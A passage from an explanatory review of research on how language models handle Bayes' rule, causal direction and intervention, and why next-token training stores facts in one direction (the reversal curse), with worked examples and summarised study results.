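Another approach is to measure the probabilities a model assigns to text instead of asking it for numbers. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) did this with small models that had no chat training. One example measured how likely a model was to continue with a preference for "social observers" after text naming Jane Austen as a favourite author, and after text naming Shakespeare. It then measured how much stating that preference first shifted the model's odds between the two authors. By Bayes' rule, the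 odds should change by a factor equal to the likelihood ratio, which is the ratio of the first two probabilities.

The correlation between the expected and actual shifts, on a logarithmic scale, ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a 15-billion-parameter Qwen model. However, the models shifted less than half as far as their own likelihoods implied. The method may partly explain this, because the descriptions were much less probable as text than the authors' names.

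The reversal curse could also affect this kind of test. A model that easily gets from "Jane Austen" to "social observers" but not back would seem to violate Bayes' rule, even if its reasoning about probability was fine. An earlier study found that GPT-4 was no more consistent with Bayes' rule than GPT-3.5, and attributed this to the reversal curse. Imran and colleagues doubt that explanation because consistency improved with model size in their test. They suspect that the earlier study's measure penalised confident models.

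Some apparent successes are also less informative than they look. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet that a man and a woman worked at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated who was the doctor, before and after learning that one of them had performed surgery. They also estimated the share of doctors and the share of nurses who perform surgery. Their updated estimates were close to what Bayes' rule gives from their other answers. But they almost always said that 0% of nurses perform surgery, so the one who performed surgery had to be the doctor, whatever the starting estimate. The task therefore can't show whether the models would neglect a base rate that mattered.

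The order of the questions also affected Claude's answers. When Claude estimated the shares first, it said in all 210 trials that the surgeon was certainly the doctor. When it estimated them last, its median answer was 95%, which doesn't fit its later claim that nurses never perform surgery. Stating the relevant numbers first seems to have helped it use them.

### Puzzles, patients and missing numbers

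Current models have little trouble with classic puzzles about base rates. *CogBias* (2026) cites 2024 research in which GPT-4 neglected base rates about as often as people do. But *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) found that the latest commercial models no longer made the mistakes that earlier studies reported on classic tests. It cautions that this may not mean the models reason better. They have probably read many solutions to these puzzles. Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, count base-rate neglect among the well-established biases of language models. That description now seems too strong for reasoning models that are given all the numbers.

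Language models have had more trouble applying Bayes' rule than stating it. In *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence* (2023), ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out the rule correctly for a problem about breast cancer screening. But to find the share of women who test positive, it added 8 in 1,000 to 95 in 990, although the two fractions have different denominators. The correct share was 103 in 1,000.

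More recent models still make some mistakes on less familiar problems. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, all five models scored close to 100%, but their errors were concentrated in questions that needed Bayes' rule or involved scientific knowledge that is changing. Models from different companies also gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions.

In real cases, a model often has to estimate the probabilities itself. *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses* compared an earlier model with 553 clinicians. For a patient who might have pneumonia, the reference probability was 25–42% before a test and 46–65% after a positive result. The model's median estimates were 72% and 95%, and the clinicians' were 80% and 95%. According to the reference figures, a positive result should multiply the odds of pneumonia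 by about 2.6, but the model's estimates raised them by a factor of about 7. The model therefore overestimated both the initial probability and the strength of the test, and neither error is the inverse fallacy.

None of these studies checks for the inverse fallacy in everyday questions without numbers. A simple test would be to tell a model that most people with an invented disease have a rash and that Ann has a rash, then ask whether she probably has the disease. The right answer is that it depends on how common the disease and the rash are. A model that can apply Bayes' rule perfectly might still say yes, because nothing in the question prompts it to calculate.

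A model that reverses a conditional probability correctly can still get a wrong answer if the probabilities it starts with are wrong. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) found that models produced nearly Bayesian results with some methods of updating their beliefs, but seemed to follow a learned rule of thumb with others. The rule of thumb often did better on the final task than an exact Bayesian calculation, which suggests that the models' underlying probabilities were wrong.

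## Cause and effect

Bayes' rule can convert the probability of an effect given its cause into the probability of the cause given the effect, but the direction of causation stays the same. A wet street is evidence of rain, but wetting the street doesn't cause rain.

### Seeing and doing

Suppose it rains on 20% of days in a town, and the main street gets wet on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry ones. The table shows what to expect over 100 days, first if people leave the street alone and then if someone hoses it every day:

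| | Days with rain | Days without rain | Chance of rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All days | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Days when the street is wet | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Days when the street is dry | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| Days when someone hoses the street | 20 | 80 | 20% |

Someone who sees a wet street should raise their estimate of the chance of rain from 20% to 69%. Hosing the street every day for 100 days makes it wet on all of them, but it still rains on only 20.

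Ordinary probability notation has no way to express this difference. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, use the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which adds a "do" for interventions:

P(rain | wet) = 0.69

P(rain | do(wet)) = 0.20

To work out the effect of an intervention, we disconnect the thing we change from its usual causes and set its value ourselves. If someone hoses the street every day, it is wet whether or not it rains, so we can't infer rain from a wet street. If we instead made it rain, perhaps by seeding clouds, the street would still get wet 90% of the time, because its wetness would still depend on the rain.

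The counts for the untouched street could be the same if wet streets caused rain, so they don't show which way the causation runs. Ambuehl and colleagues explain that, with only two variables, a model in which X causes Y and a model in which Y causes X can fit the same observations equally well. A language model therefore can't learn the direction only from how often rain and wet streets occur together. It also needs other evidence, such as a text that names the cause or reports what happened when someone intervened.

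Seeing and doing can also differ when neither event causes the other. Low air pressure makes a barometer needle fall and brings storms, so a falling needle is a sign of a storm, but pushing the needle down does not affect the weather. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof for the simplest case, in which X and Y both copy a common cause. Observing that X is on makes it certain that Y is on, while switching X on leaves the probability that Y is on unchanged.

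Confusing an effect with a cause can lead to bad decisions. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an example by the economist Ran Spiegler, in which a woman believes that a harmless symptom of a disease is its cause. She can take a supplement that hides the symptom but doesn't affect the disease. While she doesn't take it, she sees the symptom and the disease occur together and concludes that the supplement would help. If she always takes it, the link disappears from her data, so she decides that the supplement is useless and cuts down. In Spiegler's model, she ends up taking it some of the time.

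### What explains what

Explanations have a direction too. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow. More generally:

shadow length = pole height / tan(angle of the sun)

Given the sun's angle, we can calculate the length of a pole's shadow from the pole's height, or the height from the shadow. But while the pole's height explains the shadow's length, the pole is 10 metres high because someone built it that way, not because of its shadow.

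The flagpole example, usually credited to the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger, is a standard objection to the view that we explain a fact whenever we deduce it from a law of nature and other facts. Both deductions about the flagpole are valid, but only one is an explanation. A common response is that explanations have to go from cause to effect. Apparent exceptions usually fit this rule. If an architect chose the height so that the shadow would reach a certain bench, the architect's plan explains the height, and the plan came before both the pole and the shadow.

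The word "because" can introduce either a cause or a reason for believing something. "The street is wet because it rained" gives a cause, while "It must have rained, because the street is wet" gives a reason for believing that it rained. Both are sensible, although "because" comes before the cause in the first and before the effect in the second. "It rained because the street was wet" is false as a claim about causes, but people might say it loosely to give their evidence. A model has to work out from context whether a speaker is giving a cause or evidence.

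### When causation runs both ways

If one particular event caused another, the second didn't cause the first. For example, if a storm caused a power cut, the power cut didn't cause the storm. But general quantities often affect each other. Higher incomes lead people to spend more, and their spending raises other people's incomes.

Such a feedback loop doesn't require any event to cause its own cause. Ambuehl and colleagues describe the usual solution of giving each quantity a date. Income in one period affects spending in the next, and that spending affects later income, so each step runs forwards in time.

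"A causes B" rules out "B causes A" when A and B are single events, but not when they are quantities that change over time. A model that took every causal statement to rule out its reverse would wrongly infer from "income affects spending" that spending does not affect income.

### Order of mention mistaken for cause

The best-known experiment on how language models learn causal direction is now mainly of historical interest because it used Meta's Llama 2 models. In *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can infer causes from other information or only repeat causal claims they have read. They invented 100 events with names like "event10" and decided which caused which. They then fine-tuned models on 36,000 short texts that described when the events happened but didn't state any causes.

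One version of the texts always put the earlier event first, as in "event10 preceded event12", and another put the later event first, as in "event12 followed event10". The model then chose between three options: event10 caused event12, event12 caused event10, or neither caused the other. The table shows how often the smallest model picked the true cause. Guessing would give 33%.

| Order in training | Test wording "event10 causes event12" | Test wording "event12 is caused by event10" |
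|---|---|---|
| Earlier event first | 92.6% | 1.9% |
| Later event first | 0% | 100% |

The models succeeded only when the test named the events in the same order as the training texts. A model trained on "event10 preceded event12" usually preferred the incorrect "event10 is caused by event12" to the correct "event12 is caused by event10". Versions of Llama 2 up to ten times larger did the same.

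The models probably inferred nothing about causes, although Joshi and colleagues conclude that the models inferred them from the order of mention. The test measured the probability each model assigned to the last event's number, given the rest of the sentence. A model that had learned only that "event12" tends to come after "event10" would get the same scores. The models also behaved this way with sentences that had nothing to do with causes, such as "event10 is related to event12". This looks like the reversal curse in a different setting. The next section discusses why order matters so much to these models.

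Joshi and colleagues took 40 familiar causal relations, such as smoking and cancer, and searched a large public collection of training text for places where the cause and effect appeared close together. The cause came first 60.8% of the time. Treating whichever is mentioned first as the cause would therefore be more accurate than guessing, but it would be wrong in about four cases out of ten.

When as few as a tenth of the training sentences named the events in the other order, the models relied on order much less. Models that had read both orders learned that a later event can't cause an earlier one, which they got right 76.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But they also tended to conclude that the earlier event had caused the later one. Larger models made this error, known as *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"), more often. When the smallest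 model had only two options, it chose "causes" over "does not cause" 71.3% of the time.

To fix this, Joshi and colleagues added explicit statements to the training texts, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". The model then answered more often that two events had no causal relation when the training texts contained no such statement about that pair.

This repair is only partial. The researchers designed these test pairs so that the earlier event really did cause the later one. The models' original answer, that it did, was therefore true but unwarranted, while the repaired answer was false and equally unwarranted. The models couldn't give the right response, which was that order in time doesn't settle the question. The experiment does show that explicit statements about some events can change a model's inferences about others.

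The models did worse when the texts gave stronger evidence of causation by saying that one event would not have happened without another. With these texts, the smallest model picked the true cause 28.7% of the time, slightly below chance, and larger models did no better.

### Causal direction in newer models

Later work suggests that the order in which a text states cause and effect still affects models, though less drastically. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, collected causal statements from sources such as Wikipedia, news and medical texts. They rewrote each statement in two versions, one with the cause first and one with the effect first, and asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, to identify the causal relations. Some models did much worse when the effect came first, especially when the text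 used indirect wording such as "stem from" or "contribute to" instead of "because".

Wu and colleagues also argue that models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes, because next-token prediction follows the order of the words, whereas a causal model calculates the probability of each event from its direct causes. This goes too far, because a calculation that runs in word order can represent any pattern of probabilities, including one that results from causes. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Richens and Everitt that any system, human or artificial, that adapts well to a wide enough range of changed conditions must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly. Testing is needed to find out whether a given language model has done so.

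In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the text of 292 academic papers and asked them to reconstruct each paper's diagram of causes and effects. When a model found a link that was in the diagram, it reversed cause and effect less than 1.1% of the time. The researchers had searched for "causal loop diagrams", which in effect selected for feedback loops. About 90% of the diagrams contained such loops, and the models did as well on these diagrams as on the others.

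Finding the links was much harder, and the best models recovered only about 30% of them, on a measure that gave important links more weight. The low reversal rate therefore covers only the links that models found, which were probably the more obvious ones. Background knowledge would also help models get the direction of many links right, for example that rainfall affects the grain harvest and not the other way round. A stricter test would use invented causes, as Joshi and colleagues did, and let models answer that the text does not establish the direction.

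Evidence about time gives some reason for caution. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could identify how events in a story were related in time. On pairs where one event happened before the other, GPT-6-Luna was right 43.6% of the time when the story presented them in order, but only 28.2% when it presented the later event first. A Gemini model's accuracy fell from 45.0% to 21.4%, though the order in which the prompt listed the events seems to have affected it more than the order of the story. A statistical analysis with controls found no significant effect of story order, but according to the paper, one of the controls removed part of that effect. A model could make these errors about time and still correctly identify which event caused which.

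A model that gets the order of events wrong can blame the wrong cause. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of how models diagnose faults in cloud computing systems, lists this as a type of error. In its example, memory problems began at 12:15 and a background save began at 12:20, but the model blamed the save. An ordinary program could catch this mistake by comparing the two times.

*Under the Shadow of Babel* (2025) examined attention in language models, the weight they give to different parts of a text as they process it. When Chinese sentences named the final effect first, the models gave the most attention to that effect rather than the original cause. This is consistent with a tendency to treat whatever comes first as the cause, but attention is only an indirect sign of what a model will answer.

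### Predicting effects and diagnosing causes

Psychologists call reasoning from cause to effect "predictive" and reasoning from effect to cause "diagnostic". People tend to trust prediction more, even when both are equally reliable. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a 1980 study in which Tversky and Kahneman asked which was more likely, that the daughter of a blue-eyed mother has blue eyes or that the mother of a blue-eyed girl does. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, Bayes' rule makes the two probabilities equal. Most people thought the daughter was more likely to have blue eyes. They also thought they could predict a son's height from his father's more accurately than a father's height from his son's.

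One explanation is that people think of other possible causes when they reason from effect to cause but forget them when they reason from cause to effect. Knowing the other causes can also reduce base-rate neglect, as it did when researchers told people that harmless cysts cause false positives in breast cancer screening.

Evidence of another cause can weaken a diagnosis. Suppose a cleaning lorry is the only thing that wets the street on dry days. It comes on 10% of days, whatever the weather, and always leaves the street wet. A wet street by itself still makes the chance of rain 69%. If we then learn that the lorry came, the chance falls back to 20%, because the lorry would have wetted the street anyway. This effect is called "explaining away". If we learn instead that the lorry didn't come, rain is certain.

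Explaining away depends on the direction of causation. If the wet street had caused both the rain and the lorry's visit, then once we knew the street was wet, hearing about the lorry would tell us nothing more about rain. So this pattern can show whether a model uses the causal direction it was given, which observations of only two events can't show.

Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, used it to compare four models with 48 students from an earlier experiment. Everyone read about two independent causes of one effect. In one example, high urbanisation and low interest in religion each caused high social mobility. They then rated how likely one of the three was, from 0 to 100, given information about the others. The descriptions contained no probabilities, so there were no exact right answers, but some patterns make more sense than others:

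| | Effect more likely with more causes | Explaining away | Are the two causes independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Yes | Weak | One made the other seem more likely |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Strongest | One made the other seem slightly less likely |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | Stronger than students | Closest to independent |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | None | Linked more strongly than by students |
| Gemini Pro | Yes | None | Linked more strongly than by students |

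All four models predicted effects from causes sensibly, so a test of only that direction would not have told them apart. They differed when reasoning from effects to causes. Given that the effect had occurred, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro rated one cause as more likely when the other was present. They seem to have treated the two causes and the effect as associated with each other, without using the direction of the causal links.

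More recent models do much better. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025) found explaining away in 27 of 30 model versions, and in 24 of them it was stronger than in people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) found that most models also treated the two causes as independent, which people often fail to do. To test whether the models relied on familiar content, the researchers replaced the variable names with random strings and added irrelevant text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers hardly changed. Those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite changed more, but reasoning step by step helped.

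Stronger explaining away isn't always better. People allowed more for causes that the description didn't mention, while many models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. In the wet street example, such a model would treat rain as certain if told that the lorry hadn't come, but a person might think of a burst pipe. Neither approach was wrong in the experiment, because the instructions didn't specify whether to consider other causes. In a real diagnosis, assuming that the listed causes were the only ones would be risky.

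These experiments didn't directly compare the same models' confidence in matched predictions and diagnoses, as Tversky and Kahneman did with people, so it is still unclear whether language models share the human preference for reasoning from cause to effect.

### When models mistake seeing for doing

A model can correctly identify which way causation runs and still answer a question about an intervention as if it were about an observation. *CausalT5k* (2026) measured this with 1,360 cases in which two things were correlated but the evidence didn't support a causal claim. GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted the claim in 17.3% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 3.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 1.5%. However, rejecting the claim was always correct, so a model that rejected every causal claim would have scored perfectly.

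Error rates were far higher on CLadder, a set of questions that state the causal links and probabilities and often require calculation. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) reports that five models confused observation with intervention in 31.1% to 47.6% of cases, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowest and the small GPT-5.4-nano highest. More capable models did better on both tests. Some of these errors may come from other steps, since CLadder questions require more than distinguishing observation from intervention.

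Small models also seem to rely on familiar names. *Caliper* (2026) replaced the names in CLadder questions with unfamiliar ones. Across five small models, accuracy on questions about interventions fell by 7.6 points on average, while accuracy on questions about observations hardly changed. A model that knows smoking causes cancer can answer some questions about banning cigarettes without using the causal links in the prompt, but it can't do this when the names are unfamiliar.

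Training can reduce this dependence, at least on similar questions. *Vernier* (2026) used a training method that raised two Qwen models' accuracy from about 60% to between 95% and 100% on 57 intervention questions held back from training, with either kind of name. The same method didn't help Phi-3-mini, a smaller model from Microsoft. Because the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, the models may have learned how CLadder works without becoming much better at predicting the effects of actions such as hosing the street.

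## Why next-token training stores facts in one direction

When a next-token model trains on the sentence "Verdi composed *Aida*", it practices predicting the opera from the composer, but not the composer from the opera. A single training step in a very small model shows why.

### One training step

Suppose a model knows only four names, Verdi, Aida, Bizet and Carmen, and each training text consists of two of them. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the ‘Reversal Curse’ via Training Dynamics*, analyse models of this kind. In the simplest case, the weights form a table, Θ, with a row for each name the model might read and a column for each name that might come next. The probability that name y follows name x depends only on row x:

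p(y | x) = exp(Θ_xy) / Σ_v exp(Θ_xv)

If all the weights start at zero, every name has a 25% chance of coming next. Training on the text "Verdi Aida" then adjusts the weights to raise p(Aida | Verdi). The standard update adds η × (1 − p) to the weight for Aida in the Verdi row and subtracts η × p from each of the others. Here p is the current probability of the name in question, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, the weights become:

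| Name read | Next: Verdi | Next: Aida | Next: Bizet | Next: Carmen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdi | −0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Aida | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bizet | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Carmen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The chance of Aida after Verdi rises from 25% to 48%, and more training steps would bring it close to 100%. But the chance of Verdi after Aida depends on the Aida row, which hasn't changed, so it stays at 25%. Only a text in which Verdi comes after Aida would raise it.

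Real models represent names as vectors and use the same weights for many facts, instead of keeping a separate row for each name, so training on one order could affect the other. Zhu and colleagues prove that this effect is small if the vectors are random and have enough dimensions. Training can then make the model almost perfect in the trained order while it remains poor in the reverse order. This also holds for a model with earlier training, as long as it doesn't already favour the right answer. The result fits Berglund and colleagues' finding that training GPT-3 on a fact in one order didn't measurably raise the probability of the right name in the other.

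A training objective that always strengthened both directions would avoid the problem, but Zhu and colleagues point out that a model trained this way on "John is tall" might also learn "tall is John".

### A proof with two facts

The main theorem concerns a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with a single layer. Each training text has three tokens: a name, an arrow for the relation and another name. The arrow → might mean "composed", and ← would then mean "was composed by". Suppose the model reads about Verdi in both orders but about Bizet in only one:

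| Text | In the training data? | Probability of the last name after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi → Aida | Yes | Close to 1 |
| Aida ← Verdi | Yes | Close to 1 |
| Bizet → Carmen | Yes | Close to 1 |
| Carmen ← Bizet | No | At most 1/M |

M is the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, so 1/M is the probability of guessing the right token at random. A person could use the two texts about Verdi to work out that ← is the inverse of →, and then apply this to Bizet. The model can't, because its prediction depends only on the weights for the name that comes first, and no training text starts with Carmen.

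However, the arrow has no effect on this model's predictions, so no number of examples could have taught it a rule about arrows. Larger models might learn one, so Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 140 pairs of names in both orders and 60 pairs in only one order. After 3,000 passes through the data, it had learned the training texts almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the missing orders.

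The same method of proof applies to chains of facts. If a one-layer model learns "A → B" and "B → C" from separate texts, it doesn't learn to go directly from A to C, though it can still reach C by writing out B first. So the reversal curse is one case of a wider limitation. A model that learns facts separately doesn't automatically store what follows from them.

### Earlier evidence from influence functions

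*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) reported the same asymmetry a month before Berglund and colleagues named the reversal curse. Influence functions estimate how much adding a training example would change the probability a model gives to a particular answer. The researchers invented a country and a politician, then estimated which training sentences would help a model name Zorald Pfaff as the first President of the Republic of Astrobia.

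Sentences that mentioned the office before the name had a strong influence. "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" had much less. When the researchers deleted the office from this sentence, its influence stayed the same, so it seems to have helped only by making the name more familiar. A test with invented substances gave a similar result.

Order also affected translation. When a model with 52 billion parameters translated from English to Mandarin, training texts with the English first had far more influence than texts with the Mandarin first. Smaller models showed the same pattern.

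These scores estimate what training would do, and the researchers didn't retrain the models to check them. Berglund and colleagues later did train models on one order, and their results agree with the estimates. They also cite research showing that other primates often fail to reverse an association they learned in one order.

### Knowing the inverse but not the order

*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* uses models trained from scratch on data about invented people to test whether models fail to reverse family relations because they don't connect words like "father" and "son" or because of the order of the names.

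The training paragraphs each described three people, using pairs of inverse relations, such as father and son, and relations the researchers treated as symmetric, such as friend and spouse. For most groups, the paragraphs stated every relation from both ends. For another 500 groups they stated it from one end only, for example "Adam is the father of Ben" but not "Ben is the son of Adam". The researchers then asked about the missing statements:

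- "Who is the son of Adam?" requires the inverse relation but keeps the trained order, because the question gives Adam and asks for Ben.
- "Ben is the son of whom?" requires the inverse relation and also reverses the order, because it gives Ben and asks for Adam.

At their best, the models got more than 95% of the first kind right, so they had learned that the two relations were inverses. They did much worse on the second kind. Symmetric relations such as "friend of" showed the same gap, even though each is its own inverse, so the model has no second relation word to learn. The models therefore can't be failing mainly because they don't know the inverse relation.

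The models did have some success in the reverse order. Accuracy peaked at about 50% on questions like "Who is the father of Ben?", which kept the relation word but reversed the order of the names. This may be because the researchers shuffled the sentences in the paragraphs, so Ben's name often appeared before Adam's. A model that remembered only which three people belonged together could guess between the other two and be right half the time.

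The training texts stated people's jobs in both orders, as in "chef is the job of Adam" and "Adam works as a chef", and the models then did almost equally well in both directions. A diffusion model, which learns through a form of masked training, also showed almost no gap on family relations, although the researchers describe this comparison as preliminary.

Learning a rule and storing facts were partly separate. With 2,000 groups in the training data, the models answered questions about stored facts well but couldn't apply the inverse relation to new people in a prompt. With 10,000 groups, they completed at least 95% of such prompts correctly. But as the number of groups rose to 200,000, accuracy on stored facts fell below 5%, probably because models of the same size had too many names to memorise.

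### Thousands of examples don't teach reversal

Other studies gave models many examples of reversed facts and found that they still couldn't reverse a new one. In *RECALL*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer transformer on number codes that stood for sentences like "Mary kicks a bottle". The model read every fact in this order and half of them also in reverse, as in "a bottle is kicked by Mary". It scored zero on the reversed versions of the other half.

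In *Latent learning* (2025), Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues left out a much smaller share of the reversals. They trained a model on 20,000 facts about 1,000 invented things and on 99% of their reversals. Its accuracy on the other 200 reversals was still close to zero.

These results seem to conflict with the 95% accuracy on family relations, but the questions differed:

| Study | Facts trained in both orders | Order of names in the test | Result |
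|---|---|---|---|
| *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* | Relations in most groups | Same as in training | Above 95% at best |
| *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* | Relations in most groups | Reversed | Much lower |
| Zhu and colleagues | 140 of 200 pairs | Reversed | No better than guessing |
| Nwadike and colleagues | Half | Reversed | 0% |
| Lampinen and colleagues | 19,800 of 20,000 | Reversed | Close to 0% |

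The models could learn from examples that one relation is the inverse of another, and could apply this when a question kept the names in the same order as in training. But the examples did not create a link from the second name back to the first in a new fact.

Nwadike and colleagues conclude that next-token training can't teach a model to reverse new facts, even with examples. Their experiment used one small model, which is too little evidence for such a broad conclusion. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues dispute the view that the curse is a fundamental limit of autoregressive models. The next section describes their method.

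Lampinen and colleagues see the failure as part of a broader difference between language models and animals. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When they were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to what they needed. Psychologists call this "latent learning" because the rats had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for either.

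Language models seem to learn mainly what helps with the task they are training on. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues trained models on codebooks that replaced each symbol with another. A model could recite a whole codebook and use the entries it had practised, but it couldn't use entries it had only read. This test didn't reverse any relation, so the problem isn't limited to the order of names.

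### Ways back to the earlier name

A next-token model does contain some information about the reverse direction. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an earlier text given a later one is proportional to:

P(later text | earlier text) × P(earlier text)

The model can calculate both factors for any earlier text we suggest, but the right text is hard to find. Nwadike and colleagues point out that with a vocabulary of v tokens, there are v^k possible earlier texts of length k. The reasoning models in effect did a small part of this search when they found an invented celebrity by going through the names they could recall.

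Repetition in the training text can let a model recover earlier items using only forward steps. In one experiment, a small model memorised sequences such as 79, 155, 264, 79. When the researchers gave it 264, it continued with 79 and then 155, the number before 264 in the original sequence. It could do this because the repeated 79 led back to the beginning.

Titles may play a similar role in ordinary text. Wikipedia's article on the US national anthem uses the phrase "Star-Spangled Banner" 73 times, so many parts of the article lead back to the title, and the title leads to the lyrics. When Nwadike and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the line before "O say does that star-spangled banner yet wave", it gave a wrong one. They got better results by asking a model to recall the surrounding lines first and then pick out the right one. This worked for GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B on every poem, speech and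 nursery rhyme they tried. But the test doesn't show that repeated titles were responsible, since a model could also recite a familiar passage from the beginning until it reached the line.

Another solution is to put the original text back in the prompt. Lampinen and colleagues gave their model a search system that always found the relevant training text, along with some irrelevant ones. With it, the model reversed the 200 facts very well, but it first had to learn to use the retrieved texts. When no single training text contained both a fact and its reversal, accuracy with the search system was only about 12%.

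Related facts can help even without a search system, as they did in the earlier tests on fine-tuned models. In a dataset about categories, the model did fairly well on missing reversals when similar things had similar properties, but less well when the researchers removed most of these clues.

### One concept in two roles

In *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, Wang and Sun (2026) look for the cause in how transformers represent concepts. The binding problem is a long-standing question in neuroscience and cognitive science: how does a mind combine separate pieces of information, such as a colour and a shape, into one thing? Wang and Sun suggest transformers have trouble with this in two ways.

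One possible cause is inconsistency. A model may represent the opera Carmen differently when a fact starts with the name than when the name is the answer, so what it learns in one case doesn't carry over to the other. Another is entanglement, in which the representations of different concepts overlap. Learning about one opera could then interfere with what the model knows about another. Wang and Sun report experiments that support both ideas.

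Wang and Sun also built a model based on a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict an internal representation of the missing content rather than the exact words. They report that it is the first model to overcome the reversal curse without specially prepared training data or giving the model access to later words. Adding memory layers designed to keep concepts separate improved the results further.

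This account is compatible with the one based on training steps. In the four-name model, Carmen has a row that is used when the model reads that name and a column that is used when it predicts that name, and nothing connects the two. Zhu and colleagues explain why training changes only one of these, while Wang and Sun ask why a model has two separate representations. Wang and Sun's success with a different architecture is evidence that a model can read from left to right and still learn to reverse facts. It is weaker evidence that binding caused the failure, because the new design also changes what the model has to predict.

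A model can also answer correctly in both directions without a unified concept. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* examined models that had overcome the reversal curse through masked training and similar methods. These models seemed to store the forward and reverse versions of a fact separately. They succeeded only if training had made them predict the name that came first in the original fact. This suggests the methods worked by giving the models practice in both directions, as adding texts in the reverse order would have done.

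### Whether the training objective has a direction

By contrast, Sahasrabudhe (2025) argues in *Reversal Invariance* that next-token training has no preferred direction. According to the paper's theorem, writing every text in a collection backwards does not change the loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts the texts), provided we relabel the model's tokens and positions to match.

Even if this is right, it doesn't conflict with the reversal curse. The theorem compares one model trained on normal text with another trained on backwards text. Next-token training could work equally well in either direction and still teach each model only the direction it was trained on. The first model would learn to get from Verdi to Aida and the second from Aida to Verdi, but neither would learn both.

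The theorem also doesn't show how well an ordinary model would learn from backwards text. The proof reverses both the text and which tokens the model can see. These changes cancel out, so the model still predicts each token from the ones that came before it in the original text.

What is true is that a perfect model would have the same total loss in both directions. Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024), in *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, illustrate this with the 81 products of two digits from 1 to 9, such as 3 × 4 = 12. If each is equally likely, a perfect model gives these probabilities to the digits in turn:

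| Reading direction | First digit read | Second | Third | Fourth | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards | 3: 1/9 | 4: 1/9 | 1: certain | 2: certain | 1/81 |
| Backwards | 2: 12/81 | 1: 4/12 | 4: 1/4 | 3: certain | 1/81 |

When the model reads forwards, the first two digits are uncertain, but they determine the answer. If it reads backwards, it starts with the answer and has to predict which digits produced it. The total uncertainty is the same in both directions, but it falls in different places.

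Real models come close to this equality on ordinary text. Papadopoulos and colleagues trained identical models to predict either the next token or the previous one. The backward model's loss was 0.76% higher in English and 2.65% higher in French. They also found higher backward loss in six other languages, and the gap grew when models were larger or had longer context windows.

These differences are far too small to explain the reversal curse. A model trained on text in reverse order would probably learn to get from *Aida* to Verdi about as easily as a normal model learns to get from Verdi to *Aida*. GPT-3 answered almost no reversed questions about invented celebrities because it hadn't been trained in that direction, not because that direction was especially hard.

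### When one direction is harder to compute

Some tasks are harder in one direction. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy for a computer, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from their product. A model trained to predict "p × q = n" from left to right therefore has to learn to multiply, while predicting it from right to left requires factoring. A perfect model would have the same total loss either way, but one direction may be much harder for a real model to learn. Papadopoulos and colleagues built an artificial dataset based on this difference, and suggest that similar differences may explain the small gap in natural language.

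A reverse question can also be harder because it has several answers. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Directional Optimization Asymmetry in Transformers*, trained models on 40,000 pairs of random strings. In some datasets each string A had its own string B, and in others several A's shared the same B. The table shows how far the loss was above the lowest possible value, which takes into account that a model can't know which of several A's to choose:

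| A's for each B | Transformer, A to B | Transformer, B to A | Simpler network, A to B | Simpler network, B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 2.07 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
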